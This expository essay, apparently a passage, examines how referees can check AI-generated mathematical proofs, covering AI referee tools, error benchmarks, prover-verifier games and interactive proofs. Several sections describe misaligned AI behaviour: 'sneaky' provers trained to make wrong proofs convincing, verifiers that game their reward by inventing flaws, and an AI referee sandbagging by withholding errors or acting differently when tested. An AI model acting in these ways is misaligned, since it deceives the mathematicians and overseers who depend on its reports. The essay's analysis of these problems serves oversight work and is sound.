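A referee who trusts a known author relies on the author's record and reputation. A newly trained model has no record. The company that publishes its work has one, but it chooses what to publish, so a model that fails at most problems can still appear with a long list of successes. In place of an author's record and reputation, a referee would need the record of the same model under the same procedure, including the problems it failed to solve, which Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish.

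A respected institution's name can also lead readers to trust a proof that the institution has not validated. OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel associated with the Institute for Advanced Study, about how to release the manuscripts. The group stressed that its involvement did not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

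As Tao observed, fluent writing is no longer much of a sign of good mathematics. Bad writing has become less informative too. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the OpenAI texts AI slop, and told *Scientific American* that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Lee reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible, and told her that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". But an unreadable proof by a capable model may be correct, which is seldom true of an unreadable proof by a crank.

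An editor can still reject an unreadable paper without deciding whether its theorem is true, because it is the author's job to make a proof checkable. That rule works for any producer, but it doesn't help with a false proof that reads well.

AI proofs may also differ from human ones in ways that a referee could learn to expect. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, list earlier studies that found AI proofs wordy, too focused on local details, and more reliant on calculation than on geometric or structural insight. In their own, more exact study, from November 2026, they asked three models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, giving each model the statement and the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions it could cite. Claude Opus 4.6 proved the full set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. The human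 proofs came from Thomas Heath's English translation, which records what each proof cites.

The researchers compared two proofs of a proposition by dividing the number of citations the proofs share by the number of different citations in the two together. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. Different runs of Opus averaged about 0.68 against one another and about 0.37 against Heath. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of Heath's. The most extreme case is Proposition 5.18, on proportions. Euclid argues by contradiction from three earlier propositions, while the AI proof verifies the definition of proportion directly, so the two share no citations. The AI proofs were also longer, averaging 375 words for GPT-6 Astra, 568 for Opus and 702 for Fable, compared with 314 for Heath. When the researchers told Astra to prefer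 established propositions, its citations hardly changed.

Some of this difference may arise because the study required the models to list everything they used, whereas Euclid often leaves definitions and axioms implicit. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models also reached further back when they cited earlier propositions. But the figure of 0.68 compares one model with itself, and without a second human author we can't tell how much two people would have differed. Li and colleagues also caution that the pattern may not extend to modern mathematics.

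If a proof starts from the definitions instead of citing well-known theorems, a referee will find more of the argument written out. Each step will be easier to check, but she will have more steps to get through and fewer familiar theorems to orient her. She can't tell from this whether the proof is right, since either kind can go wrong as easily as the other.

### The main idea and the doubtful steps

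Before checking details, an expert usually asks what is new in the proof and how it gets past the obstacle that stopped everyone else. A good answer makes the expert more willing to believe the rest, because people who find such ideas can usually carry them out. It is weaker evidence than it used to be, because a language model can put together a plausible plan from the literature without being able to carry it out. A good plan can also fail on a detail, as may have happened in the manuscript with the sign error.

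A proof still fails if its method cannot prove the theorem, however detailed it is and whoever wrote it. One way to test the method, which requires no opinion about the author, is to ask whether the same argument would also prove something false. A referee who received a proof like Ampère's today could try it on Weierstrass's continuous function, which has no slope anywhere. If the theorem has an extra assumption that excludes this function, some step must use that assumption, and the referee can look for it. If every step also works for Weierstrass's function, the proof is wrong, even if she can't yet say where.

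Next she looks at the steps that seem doubtful. How well this works depends on where the flaw is. Suppose a proof has 200 steps, exactly one of which is false, and that the referee recognises a false step whenever she checks it. If she checks 20 steps at random, the chance that she finds the flaw is

20 / 200 = 10%.

To have a 95% chance of finding a single false step in a 200-step proof, a referee must check 190 steps. If the proof has ten false steps, she has about a 66% chance of finding at least one by checking 20 steps at random. But one false step can ruin a proof, and careful producers leave few.

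Referees have done better than this with human authors because they don't choose steps at random. Suppose experts would consider 20 of the 200 steps difficult, and an honest author's error falls among those 20 in 80% of cases. The 80% is illustrative, but authors and referees with the same training do tend to find the same things hard. A referee who checks only those 20 steps finds 80% of the errors with a tenth of the work, but misses any error in the other 180.

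| Steps the referee checks | Finds an honest author's error | Finds a flaw outside the difficult steps |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 difficult ones | 80% | 0% |
| 20 at random | 10% | 10% |
| 15 difficult ones and 5 others | 61% | 3% |
| All 200 | 100% | 100% |

Checking a few of the easy steps she would normally skip seems a poor compromise for a referee who suspects a hidden flaw. In the table, moving five of her 20 checks to the easy steps lowers her chance of catching an honest error by 19 percentage points and raises her chance of catching a hidden flaw by three. Checking steps at random guarantees only a 10% chance of catching the flaw, wherever it is, provided the producer can't predict her choice.

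A flaw can end up outside the difficult steps without anyone hiding it there. If the producer's developer has thrown away every proof that failed a check of the same 20 steps, any flaws in the remaining proofs are among the other 180. Optimisation against the checker can therefore make an expert's choice of steps worse than a random one.

Little is established about where AI models make unintended errors. In the Euclid study, experts confirmed 26 errors in the 1,395 proofs by Opus. Most were in proofs of hard propositions. Heath's proofs of these average 755 words, compared with 153 for the propositions where Opus cited exactly what Heath did. So a referee has some reason to be more careful with difficult theorems, as she would be with a human author, but she still doesn't know which steps to check. The count may also be too low, because the experts read only the proofs that an AI judge had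 flagged and a sample of those that took a different route from Euclid's. The judge found no errors by the two newer models, but no expert confirmed that.

OpenAI's sign error shows how small a fatal mistake can be. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, observes that an important error and a harmless typo can each involve only a couple of symbols. A human reader who finds a wrong sign in a competent paper tends to correct it in her head and read on, assuming the author had it right in the notes. With an AI proof, she has to carry the corrected sign through the rest of the argument and check whether the conclusion still follows.

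The mathematicians who looked at OpenAI's release did not have nearly enough time to check every step. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof, Infobae reports.

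### Gaps, citations and repairs

When a human author writes "it is easy to see", the referee takes it as a report that the author has checked the step, or at least could. If she can see it too, she moves on. A language model may write the phrase because mathematicians use it at such points in their papers, whether or not the step is easy or even true, so the referee can infer from it only that the proof has a gap.

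Experts also fill gaps without noticing them. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated theorems from 50 papers in the journal, one of the most selective in mathematics, into a formal language and then used AI models to search for discrepancies. In seven of the papers, the theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, and was false without it. The mathematicians presumably meant to include the assumption and their readers supplied it, so little harm was done. Filling such gaps is riskier when the producer's intentions are unknown, because a reader who supplies a missing assumption without noticing may accept a false claim.

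A referee can deal with such gaps by proving the omitted step herself, including the awkward cases in which a quantity is zero or two points coincide, or by asking the producer to write it out. Human authors can reasonably leave out routine details, which take weeks to write and bore the reader. An AI producer can write them out in minutes, so an editor can reasonably demand a full version alongside the readable one, though a person or a program still has to check it.

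Citations save even more work than omitted steps. A referee who sees a published theorem cited will usually assume that it is true, that it says what the author claims, and that it applies. A model can supply a plausible citation for which none of this holds. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought that the OpenAI papers he looked at were better at citing other authors, but he was not vouching for each citation. The referee has to open the cited paper, find the theorem and compare its assumptions with the situation in the proof. This check is tedious, but it works even if the producer is dishonest.

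Papers that cite one another within a batch need more care. A referee could have checked every line of either of the two dependent manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew and still missed the sign error, because it was in a third manuscript. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised that an error spread this way. A citation to a theorem provides some independent support when different people have proved and used it, but almost none when one model wrote both papers within the same project. It makes sense to first check the manuscripts that the others rely on.

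Referees also leave repairs to the author, and they learn something when the author has no answer, as Wiles's referees did. An AI model will usually produce some repair, so getting one means little. Each round also gives the model another chance to get a flawed proof past the same referee, who may be tired by then and inclined to check only the new passage.

This can go wrong even when everyone is trying to get the proof right. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture of Kamnitzer's. After GPT-6 Pro, an OpenAI model, repaired the proof, three more AI reviews found no errors, but another tool then found a second error that broke it. After a repair, the referee should recheck everything that uses the changed step and count the rounds of repair. If the same lemma has failed three times, she might ask for a different proof of it.

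### Tests that do not depend on the producer's motive

Some of the best tests in mathematics do not rely on the producer's text. A counterexample is the most decisive of these. A single surface of degree 6 with 53 nodes would have refuted Severi's formula, whatever anyone thought of Severi. The person who finds a counterexample does not have to find the error in the proof, and Simpson, for example, could not. Other people must still check the counterexample, which may also come from an AI system, but it is usually much shorter than the proof it refutes.

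Failing to find a counterexample is weaker evidence. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, up to any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors. This holds for every limit a person could check by hand, and first fails at 906,150,257. A failed search is even weaker evidence for a theorem about only "all sufficiently large" numbers, because no single number can be a counterexample.

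Special cases and numerical checks are good at catching the kind of mistake that sank OpenAI's three manuscripts. Suppose a long calculation uses the identity

(a − b)² = a² − 2ab − b²,

where the last sign should be a plus. Put a = 1 and b = 1. The left side is 0 and the right side is −2, so the identity is false. The referee doesn't have to understand how the author got it or why it seemed right.

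She does have to choose the numbers herself. With b = 0 both sides equal a², so a producer who supplied the test values could make the error disappear, deliberately or by picking the simplest case. Choosing at random deals with this. Two different polynomials in one variable, of degree at most 10, can agree at no more than 10 values. If she picks one of the whole numbers from 1 to 10,000 at random, the chance that she misses the difference is at most

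10 / 10,000 = 0.1%,

and a second independent choice reduces it to one in a million. As with the Miller–Rabin test, the guarantee holds against an enemy as well as against a careless friend. It also costs her almost nothing, compared with the 190 steps she would have to read for a 95% chance of finding the mistake. Most steps in a research proof are not polynomial identities, however, and many claims about infinite objects have no numerical version. She can often still run the whole argument in the smallest case where it says anything, such as dimension 1 or a group with two elements, and see whether each line remains true.

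The last test is to prove the result again without using the producer's argument, as a third group did in the dispute between the American and Japanese topologists. A referee rarely has time to reprove a hard theorem, but she can try it with a lemma. She reads the statement, covers the proof and tries to derive it herself. If she succeeds, she no longer needs the producer's proof of that lemma. If she can't, she has probably found a passage that needs slow reading, without relying on the producer's sense of what is difficult.

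Having another AI model derive the lemma again may help, but the new proof will be less independent than it looks. In the study by Li and colleagues, three runs of Opus contained 9, 7 and 10 confirmed errors. They consider these errors incidental because no proposition went wrong in all three runs, but four went wrong in two runs each. If the errors had fallen at random among the 465 propositions, we would expect about 0.5 such overlaps. Differences in difficulty probably explain much of the overlap, but a lemma the model got wrong once is still more likely than most to go wrong again. A second derivation is worth more if it comes from a person or a different kind of system, and if whoever attempts it sees only the statement.

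## Using AI models as referees

Mathematicians who face hundreds of AI-written proofs may want other AI models to referee them, because a model can read a long manuscript in minutes. If the model reports a wrong sign in line 12, a mathematician can check that line without trusting the model. If it finds no error, she has no particular line to check, and how confident she can be in the proof depends on how often the model passes wrong proofs. An AI referee can therefore be useful for finding errors long before its approval is strong evidence that a proof is correct.

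### From one prompt to a search for errors

The simplest AI referee is a language model with a prompt that contains the problem and the proof, describes what counts as a flaw, and asks for a verdict with reasons. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye et al., 2026) tested this method on 94 solutions to research-level problems, of which 59 were wrong. It used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak OpenAI model, to imitate a referee facing problems beyond its ability. With a single verdict per solution, the model rejected on average 43% of the wrong solutions, and between 5% and 10% of the correct ones.

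A model's verdict on the same proof can change from one reading to the next, so developers often ask several times and count votes. If each verdict had an independent 10% chance of passing a wrong proof, the chance that at least two out of three would pass it is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

A proof that fools a model once will often fool it again. In that case, more votes from the model only measure more precisely how convincing it finds the proof. Nie and colleagues found that most of the benefit of voting came from the first few dozen votes.

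*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to grade AI proofs of 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. The model judged each proof three times, and a proof passed if at least two of the judgements were favourable. One of the researchers then checked ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct. That is encouraging, but even if a quarter of the accepted proofs were wrong, a random sample of ten would contain no wrong ones about 6% of the time.

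Nie and colleagues built a tool called OSVerify that uses two models as referees. The proposer looks for possible errors in the whole solution, then in each of its two main parts, then in the parts of those. It is meant to miss as few errors as possible, even if it raises false alarms. The validator receives the problem, the complete solution and one proposed error, and classifies the error as not real, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. In the tests, OSVerify asked the validator 16 times about each proposed error. It scores a solution by the error that the validator most often called serious, and rejects the solution if that score reaches a chosen threshold.

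This design assumes that confirming a particular error is easier than finding one. Nie and colleagues have some evidence for this. gpt-oss-120b ranked a flawed case above a sound one 68% of the time when it judged whole solutions, and 90% of the time when it judged specific proposed errors.

They chose the threshold so that OSVerify would reject at most 5% of correct solutions, because they wanted to help experts search a large pile of candidates for a few good ones. Suppose that one candidate in ten is correct, and that a filter rejects 5% of the correct proofs and passes a share f of the wrong ones. For each correct proof she finds, an expert then reads on average

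1 + 0.9f / (0.1 × 0.95)

proofs, compared with ten if she has no filter. The table uses the rates that Nie and colleagues measured on the research-level problems.

| Filter | Wrong proofs that pass | Proofs the expert reads per correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 16 votes by one model | 64% | 7.1 |
| OSVerify | 42% | 5.0 |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 38% | 4.6 |

Halving the reading saves a lot of time. But an editor who wants to rely on the tool's approval needs it to pass few wrong proofs. It passes 42% of them, so five independent attempts would get at least one through 93% of the time. A stricter threshold would catch more wrong proofs but also reject more correct ones. It helps only up to a point, because errors that the proposer misses never reach the validator. On a set of competition-level problems, OSVerify could catch only about 85% of the wrong solutions before reaching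 this limit.

Stronger models would presumably do better than these figures. But the researchers set the thresholds using the same correct solutions they used to measure performance, so the results look somewhat better than they would on new problems. Also, only 35 of the research-level solutions were correct, so the 5% limit allowed the tool to reject just one of those.

### Errors found in research papers

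Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on real research. With GPT-6 Astra, OSVerify found the mistakes in the eleven OpenAI preprints mentioned earlier, each of which claims progress on a central problem, such as the number of unit distances among points in the plane. OpenAI's own model had missed these mistakes. Researchers need to correct such errors in their papers even if the main conclusions still hold, since other people may use a faulty lemma.

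*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, by Shurui Liu of Stanford University (November 2026), describes another case. Liu and two co-authors had drafted an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a statement about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve independent rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify found one and suggested corrections for the three places it affected. It was running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, so the way the tool organised the search may have mattered more than the strength of the model, though one draft is not enough to establish that.

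Liu also helped develop OSVerify, and warns that the notes are biased and give a personal view. Both accounts report that experts confirmed the mistakes in the eleven preprints, but neither names the experts. Q. Tang's manuscript on Kamnitzer's conjecture is the closest thing to an outside case, because Tang did not co-write the OSVerify paper, but Liu is again the one reporting what happened.

The tool's developers have published case studies on its website. This conflict of interest matters less for the reported mistakes, which a specialist can check whoever found them, than for what the case studies leave out. They omit how many of the tool's other objections to the eleven preprints the experts dismissed. A developer is also more likely to write about a draft in which the tool succeeded than about one in which it missed an error that somebody else found.

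Nie and colleagues also connected OSVerify to a program that writes proofs, and report that the two together proved three open conjectures in the Langlands program, a large web of conjectures linking number theory with other fields. OSVerify accepted the final proofs, but this is little further evidence that they are correct, because the program had used OSVerify's verdicts to guide its search. Experts later examined the proofs and confirmed them, which is stronger evidence.

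### How many errors AI referees miss

Measuring what a referee misses requires papers whose errors are already known. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems, including two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the eleven systems caught 93.

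In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted something the paper needed. For example, he removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask about this, since leaving out unfavourable measures can make a weak result look strong. Proofs can also fail by omission, for instance by covering positive and negative numbers but not zero. We can't infer from the psychology test how often AI referees would notice such a gap in a proof.

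*K2-Horizon* introduces MathErrataBench, a test of how well models find problems in mathematics preprints. It uses 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, and a list of 717 issues, most of them based on corrections that the authors made in later versions. Each model received the original version of a preprint and reported the problems it found. In one preprint, for example, a theorem claims that the error of a numerical method shrinks like the fourth power of the step size, but the formula gives only the third power.

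GPT-6 Astra found 77% of the issues, and the next best model found 54%. Astra found 45 of the 47 serious issues, meaning those that nobody could fully repair without an essentially new proof or a major loss. But it found every listed issue in only 92 of the 200 papers. All eleven models together found 90% of the issues and missed 72, of which 57 were minor, 14 moderate and one serious.

The models had more trouble with claims in the surrounding text than with theorems. On average, they found 35% of the passages that overstated what the mathematics supported, 44% of the missing or violated assumptions, and 53% of the broken proof steps. The lower rate for assumptions than for proof steps fits Litvak's result about omissions, but the difference is modest, and the assumptions category also includes assumptions that are stated but not satisfied.

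Neither test penalised false alarms, so a model could score better by reporting more issues. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 per paper, while the other models reported between two and seven. Some of the extra reports may have been real errors missing from the list, and others may have been wrong. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested older AI systems on published research. The best model found 21% of the known errors, and only about one in sixteen of its reports matched a known error. Models have evidently become much better at finding errors since then, but without similar figures for false alarms, it is hard to say how much of a referee's time they now save.

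MathErrataBench is also limited because it relies mainly on mistakes that the authors later noticed. It can't show how AI referees would do with mistakes nobody has noticed, let alone with flaws that remain because a similar AI referee has already removed all the others.

### Training a prover against its referee

One response to optimisation against an AI referee is to look for the referee's blind spots and retrain it on them. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) developed this idea for questions with yes-or-no answers in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied it to school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*.

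The game has three roles. A helpful prover earns a reward for a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover earns one for a wrong solution that convinces it. The verifier, a smaller model, has to tell the two apart. The developers know the right answer to every problem, so they can label each solution. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The verifier learns from labelled solutions to estimate how likely a solution is to be correct.
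2. The two provers practise against this verifier. The sneaky one learns which wrong solutions get a high score.
3. The verifier trains again, now with the sneaky prover's latest wrong solutions among its examples, and the next round begins.

Ideally, the trained verifier is complete, meaning it gives a score of 1 to every correct solution by the helpful prover, and sound, meaning it gives 0 to every wrong solution that anyone could write. But training only tests the verifier on wrong solutions that the sneaky prover finds, so it may become harder to fool without becoming sound.

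Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge the solutions under time pressure. As the developers hoped, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, which suggests that a solution written to be clear to a small model is also clearer to a person. Worryingly, people also became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so a prover that had practised on a small AI verifier became better at misleading people too.

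The prover that had learned to be checkable also solved fewer problems, about 60% compared with about 80% for a model trained only to get the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee, in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (February 2026), try to avoid the loss by separating solving from explaining. They first train a solver only to get the right answer, and then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solutions. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer and make the solution convincing. In its sneaky role, it receives the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier again learns from both kinds of solution.

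The experiment used small models on school mathematics. The solver got 57.0% of the answers right, and 56.9% were still right after translation. A prover that had to solve and explain at the same time got only 22.3% right. Kim and Lee suggest that this prover may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its solution, so the comparison may exaggerate the legibility tax. In the second round, the sneaky translator needed more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier, which suggests the verifier had improved. The experiment covers only two rounds, and no people judged the translated solutions.

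Moving from school mathematics to research proofs creates a further difficulty, because in these games a solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, however bad the reasoning. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had accepted 105 step-by-step arguments for answers to science questions. In 25 of these, the answer was right but a separate AI auditor rejected the argument. No human expert checked the auditor's verdicts, so some may have been wrong.

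Most research theorems have no final answer that a developer could look up, because the statement is given and only the argument is in doubt. Comparing answers therefore wouldn't show whether a translator had been faithful to a proof. The translator could smooth over a gap, making the proof easier to follow but less like what the solver wrote.

Someone has to grade the proofs used to train a verifier. If the developer rewards the verifier for giving the same grade as a human expert, it can earn the full reward on a wrong proof by giving a low grade and inventing a flaw to justify it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having another model judge whether the flaws the verifier lists exist and justify the grade. The verifier's reward depends partly on that judgement. OSVerify's validator does a similar job. Both checks make the stated objections more trustworthy,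 but neither looks for flaws that the first model didn't mention.

For a mathematician who uses an AI referee, it therefore matters whether the producer has practised against that referee. A measured rate such as 42% applies to proofs by producers that had not. If the developer used the same referee in training, or let the model revise its proof until that referee approved, a different referee, possibly even a somewhat weaker one, will give her better evidence.

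### Are several AI referees independent?

Using several referees helps most if they miss different errors. Litvak's results suggest that this depends on using different models. Running the same model three times caught nothing extra, while combining different models caught many more errors than the best one alone. In MathErrataBench, likewise, the other ten models together found 90 of the 162 issues that GPT-6 Astra missed.

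That is still far from independence. If each model missed issues at its own rate, regardless of what the others missed, all eleven would miss a given issue less than 0.1% of the time. We would then expect fewer than one of the 717 issues to be missed by every model, but 72 were. In the psychology papers, every system missed the same seven errors, when we would expect almost none if their misses were independent.

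AI referees tend to miss the same errors, partly because some errors are hard for anyone to find, whatever their training. An editor deciding how much to trust a panel's approval doesn't need to know why the referees miss the same errors. Whatever the reason, she can't multiply their error rates together to get the panel's. A producer that trains against the panel has even more to gain from the errors that every referee misses.

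Shared training is another likely reason. Most language models learn from much the same public text, including the same mathematical papers and their mistakes. Some also learn directly from other models. *K2-Horizon* trained its models partly on examples from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its test of eleven models also included Kimi K3 and a later version of the DeepSeek model. An editor who picked those two and a K2-Horizon model would get reports from three developers' models, but she would be wrong to treat them as three unrelated opinions. The connection was closer still in the *TCSAlgBench* check of ten accepted proofs, where GPT-5.5 had both written the proofs and voted on them.

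How often referees agree can be a misleading measure of their independence. Gupta and colleagues measured agreement on a scale like the earlier one for human referees, where 0 means chance agreement. Two auditors, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, scored 0.57. Two pairs of auditors built on openly available models scored about zero, which might suggest that these auditors make unrelated mistakes.

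A better explanation is that they accepted almost everything. If two auditors each accept 90% of arguments at random, they agree with probability

0.9² + 0.1² = 82%,

and the scale counts this as 0. The openly available models accepted between 89% and 94% of the arguments, so even careless auditors could have produced these figures. A high score is ambiguous too, as it is for human referees, because auditors who make the same mistakes also agree. To measure independence, someone would have to establish which arguments are actually wrong, and then count how often both auditors pass one of them.

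How the models are used may matter too. In both of Liu's cases, OSVerify ran on OpenAI's models and found mistakes that earlier checks had missed, even though OpenAI's models had done some or all of that checking. An editor could vary both the model and the procedure, for instance by asking one developer's model to check the proof in small pieces and another's to prove the main lemmas again from their statements. This is only a sensible guess, since neither benchmark varied the model and the procedure separately.

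### A referee that keeps an error to itself

The discussion so far assumes that the referee is doing its best. A referee could also sandbag by not reporting an error it has noticed. This is easiest to imagine when the same model or a closely related one wrote the proof, or when a developer has rewarded the referee for approving the developer's own work. Nobody has shown that current AI referees do this with research proofs, and ordinary failure can explain the missed errors above. But we can't tell from the report alone whether a referee overlooked an error or withheld it.

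OSVerify would not reliably prevent a model from hiding or downplaying errors. If the proposer doesn't report an error, the validator has nothing to examine. The validator could also protect a proof by calling a fatal error minor. Even models acting in good faith often misjudge errors. On MathErrataBench, when a model found an issue, it got both the severity and type exactly right in only 41% to 56% of cases. A deliberate misjudgement would therefore be hard to tell from an honest one.

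A partial remedy is to have models from different developers each search the whole proof and propose objections. One referee then can't suppress an error by withholding it, as long as another finds it and a person reads the objection. This doesn't protect against several referees that share a blind spot or a reason to withhold errors. Planted errors can reveal some withholding, but a model may behave differently if it recognises the test.

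The editor can also ask a referee that approves a proof to justify its verdict, for instance by stating where the proof uses each assumption and why the awkward cases cause no trouble. She or a colleague can then check some of these answers against the text. Such a report takes longer to read than a simple "pass", but its claims can be shown to be wrong, and a referee hiding an error has to keep it out of all of them.

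## Questioning the producer: interactive proofs and debate

Referees who question an author, as Wiles's referees did, have usually been able to rely on honest answers. In the 1980s computer scientists began to study what a checker with little computing power can learn by questioning a producer that has unlimited computing power and will give any answer, true or false, that might get its claim accepted.

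### Interactive proofs

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the definition in a modern form. The producer and the checker both know the claim. In each round the checker sends a message, which may depend on random choices of her own, and the producer replies. After the last round she accepts or rejects. The procedure is an interactive proof if it meets two conditions:

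- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest producer has a strategy that always leads the checker to accept.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the checker accepts with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the producer uses. Here δ is a small number fixed in advance.

Completeness requires only that one honest strategy works, while soundness covers every possible strategy, including making an honest mistake, lying, and training for months against this very procedure. The checker therefore doesn't have to decide which of these she is facing. If soundness covered only tested producers, she would have to worry about each new one, as she does with AI referees, whose error rates change with the producer. Soundness doesn't protect her against sandbagging, though. A producer can always make her reject a true claim by answering badly, so a rejection doesn't show that the claim is false.

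A well-known example uses networks, which are sets of numbered dots with lines joining some of them. The producer claims that two networks of 1,000 dots are really different, meaning no renumbering of the dots turns one into the other. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, renumbers its dots at random, shows the producer the result and asks which network it came from. If the two really are different, a sufficiently powerful producer can always tell. If they differ only in their numbering, the renumbered network is equally likely to have come from either, so any producer has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance that a producer making a false claim answers correctly in all of 20 rounds is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

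The checker becomes convinced that the networks differ without having seen why. She can't use the transcript to convince a colleague, who would have to trust that she tossed the coins in secret. The exchange therefore lacks the transferability that Easwaran thinks mathematicians require of published proofs.

### Freivalds' test

Rūsiņš Freivalds's 1977 test for matrix products requires even less from the producer, which only has to hand over its answer. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To find the entry in a given row and column of the product AB, one multiplies that row of A by that column of B, number by number, and adds the results. For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications.

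Suppose the producer claims that AB = C. After it has handed over C, the checker tosses a coin for each column to make a list r of 1,000 zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r:

A(Br) = Cr?

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes at most a million multiplications, so the test needs at most three million. If C is right, the two sides always agree, because A(Br) equals (AB)r.

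A small case shows what happens if C is wrong. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). The true product has rows (2, 3) and (4, 7), but the producer hands over (2, 3) and (5, 7). There are four possible lists:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (3, 7) | (3, 7) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (2, 4) | (2, 5) | fails |
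| (1, 1) | (5, 11) | (5, 12) | fails |

Half of the lists expose the error. To see that at least half always do, let D be the matrix of errors, AB − C. If C is wrong, D has an entry d that is not zero, say in row j and column k. The test passes only if every entry of Dr is zero, including the one in row j:

s + d·r_k = 0,

where s is the total contribution of the other columns. Imagine that the checker tosses the coin for r_k last. By then s is fixed. If r_k = 0, the left side is s, and if r_k = 1, it is s + d. These can't both be zero, so the last coin exposes the error with probability at least 1/2.

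Nothing in this argument depends on how the producer chose C. A wrong product passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and 20 rounds with fresh coins with probability at most

(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576.

The guarantee also remains strong when the producer tries repeatedly. If the producer submits 300 wrong products and learns from every rejection, the chance that any of them passes 20 rounds is at most 300/1,048,576, or about 0.03%. In the earlier example, where the checker passed 1% of wrong proofs, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts would succeed was 95%.

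The test only works if the producer can't predict the coin tosses. A producer that knows r before choosing C can take the correct product and change any column that r multiplies by zero without affecting Cr. Publishing 20 lists in advance would not help, because the producer could still find a row of 1,000 errors, not all zero, that cancel out on every list. Finding them means solving 20 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, which always have a nonzero solution when each must equal zero.

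The test also relies on the algebraic structure of the claim, which makes a single wrong entry affect the comparison half of the time. Without that structure, the checker could still recompute randomly chosen entries of C. Each entry takes 1,000 multiplications, so the three million multiplications in one round of Freivalds' test would be enough to recompute 3,000 of the million entries. If a single entry were wrong, she would have a 0.3% chance of finding it.

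These guarantees assume that the checker makes no mistakes herself. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* extends the mathematics to a human who sometimes does. If she carries out each round correctly with probability at least 0.9, whatever has happened before, a wrong product passes a round with probability at most

1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55,

and 20 rounds with probability at most about six in a million. But a correct product may fail whenever she slips, and her chance of getting through 20 rounds without a slip may be as low as 0.9^20, or 12%. More rounds therefore protect her against false claims and make her more likely to reject true ones. A computer can do the arithmetic for Freivalds' test, but the problem remains wherever a person has to judge an argument.

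### Why a referee can't sample an ordinary proof this way

Two theorems seem to make something similar possible for proofs in general. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of yes-or-no questions that have interactive proofs with a fast checker. PSPACE is the set that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in certain games on very large boards. The checker could never work through all the possible games herself, but she can check the answer by questioning a producer that has.

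The PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem, published in full in 1998, applies to written proofs. If a computer can check a proof in a reasonable time, the producer can rewrite the proof so that a checker has a fair chance of catching a false claim by reading three randomly chosen bits. The checker can repeat the test until she is satisfied.

The rewriting spreads any error so widely that a random check will probably find it, as the list r does for a matrix product. In an ordinary proof, a false step stays in one place, where random checks will probably miss it. But before the proof can be rewritten, someone must make it exact enough for a program to check every step. By then the referee's work of filling the gaps is done, and a proof assistant can check the whole proof. The PCP theorem could save computing time at that point, but not an expert's time.

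Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that an expert's judgement of whether each step is valid can't replace the formal version. Both theorems are false if the rules of checking include a "black box", meaning something that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect, and human judgement is such a black box.

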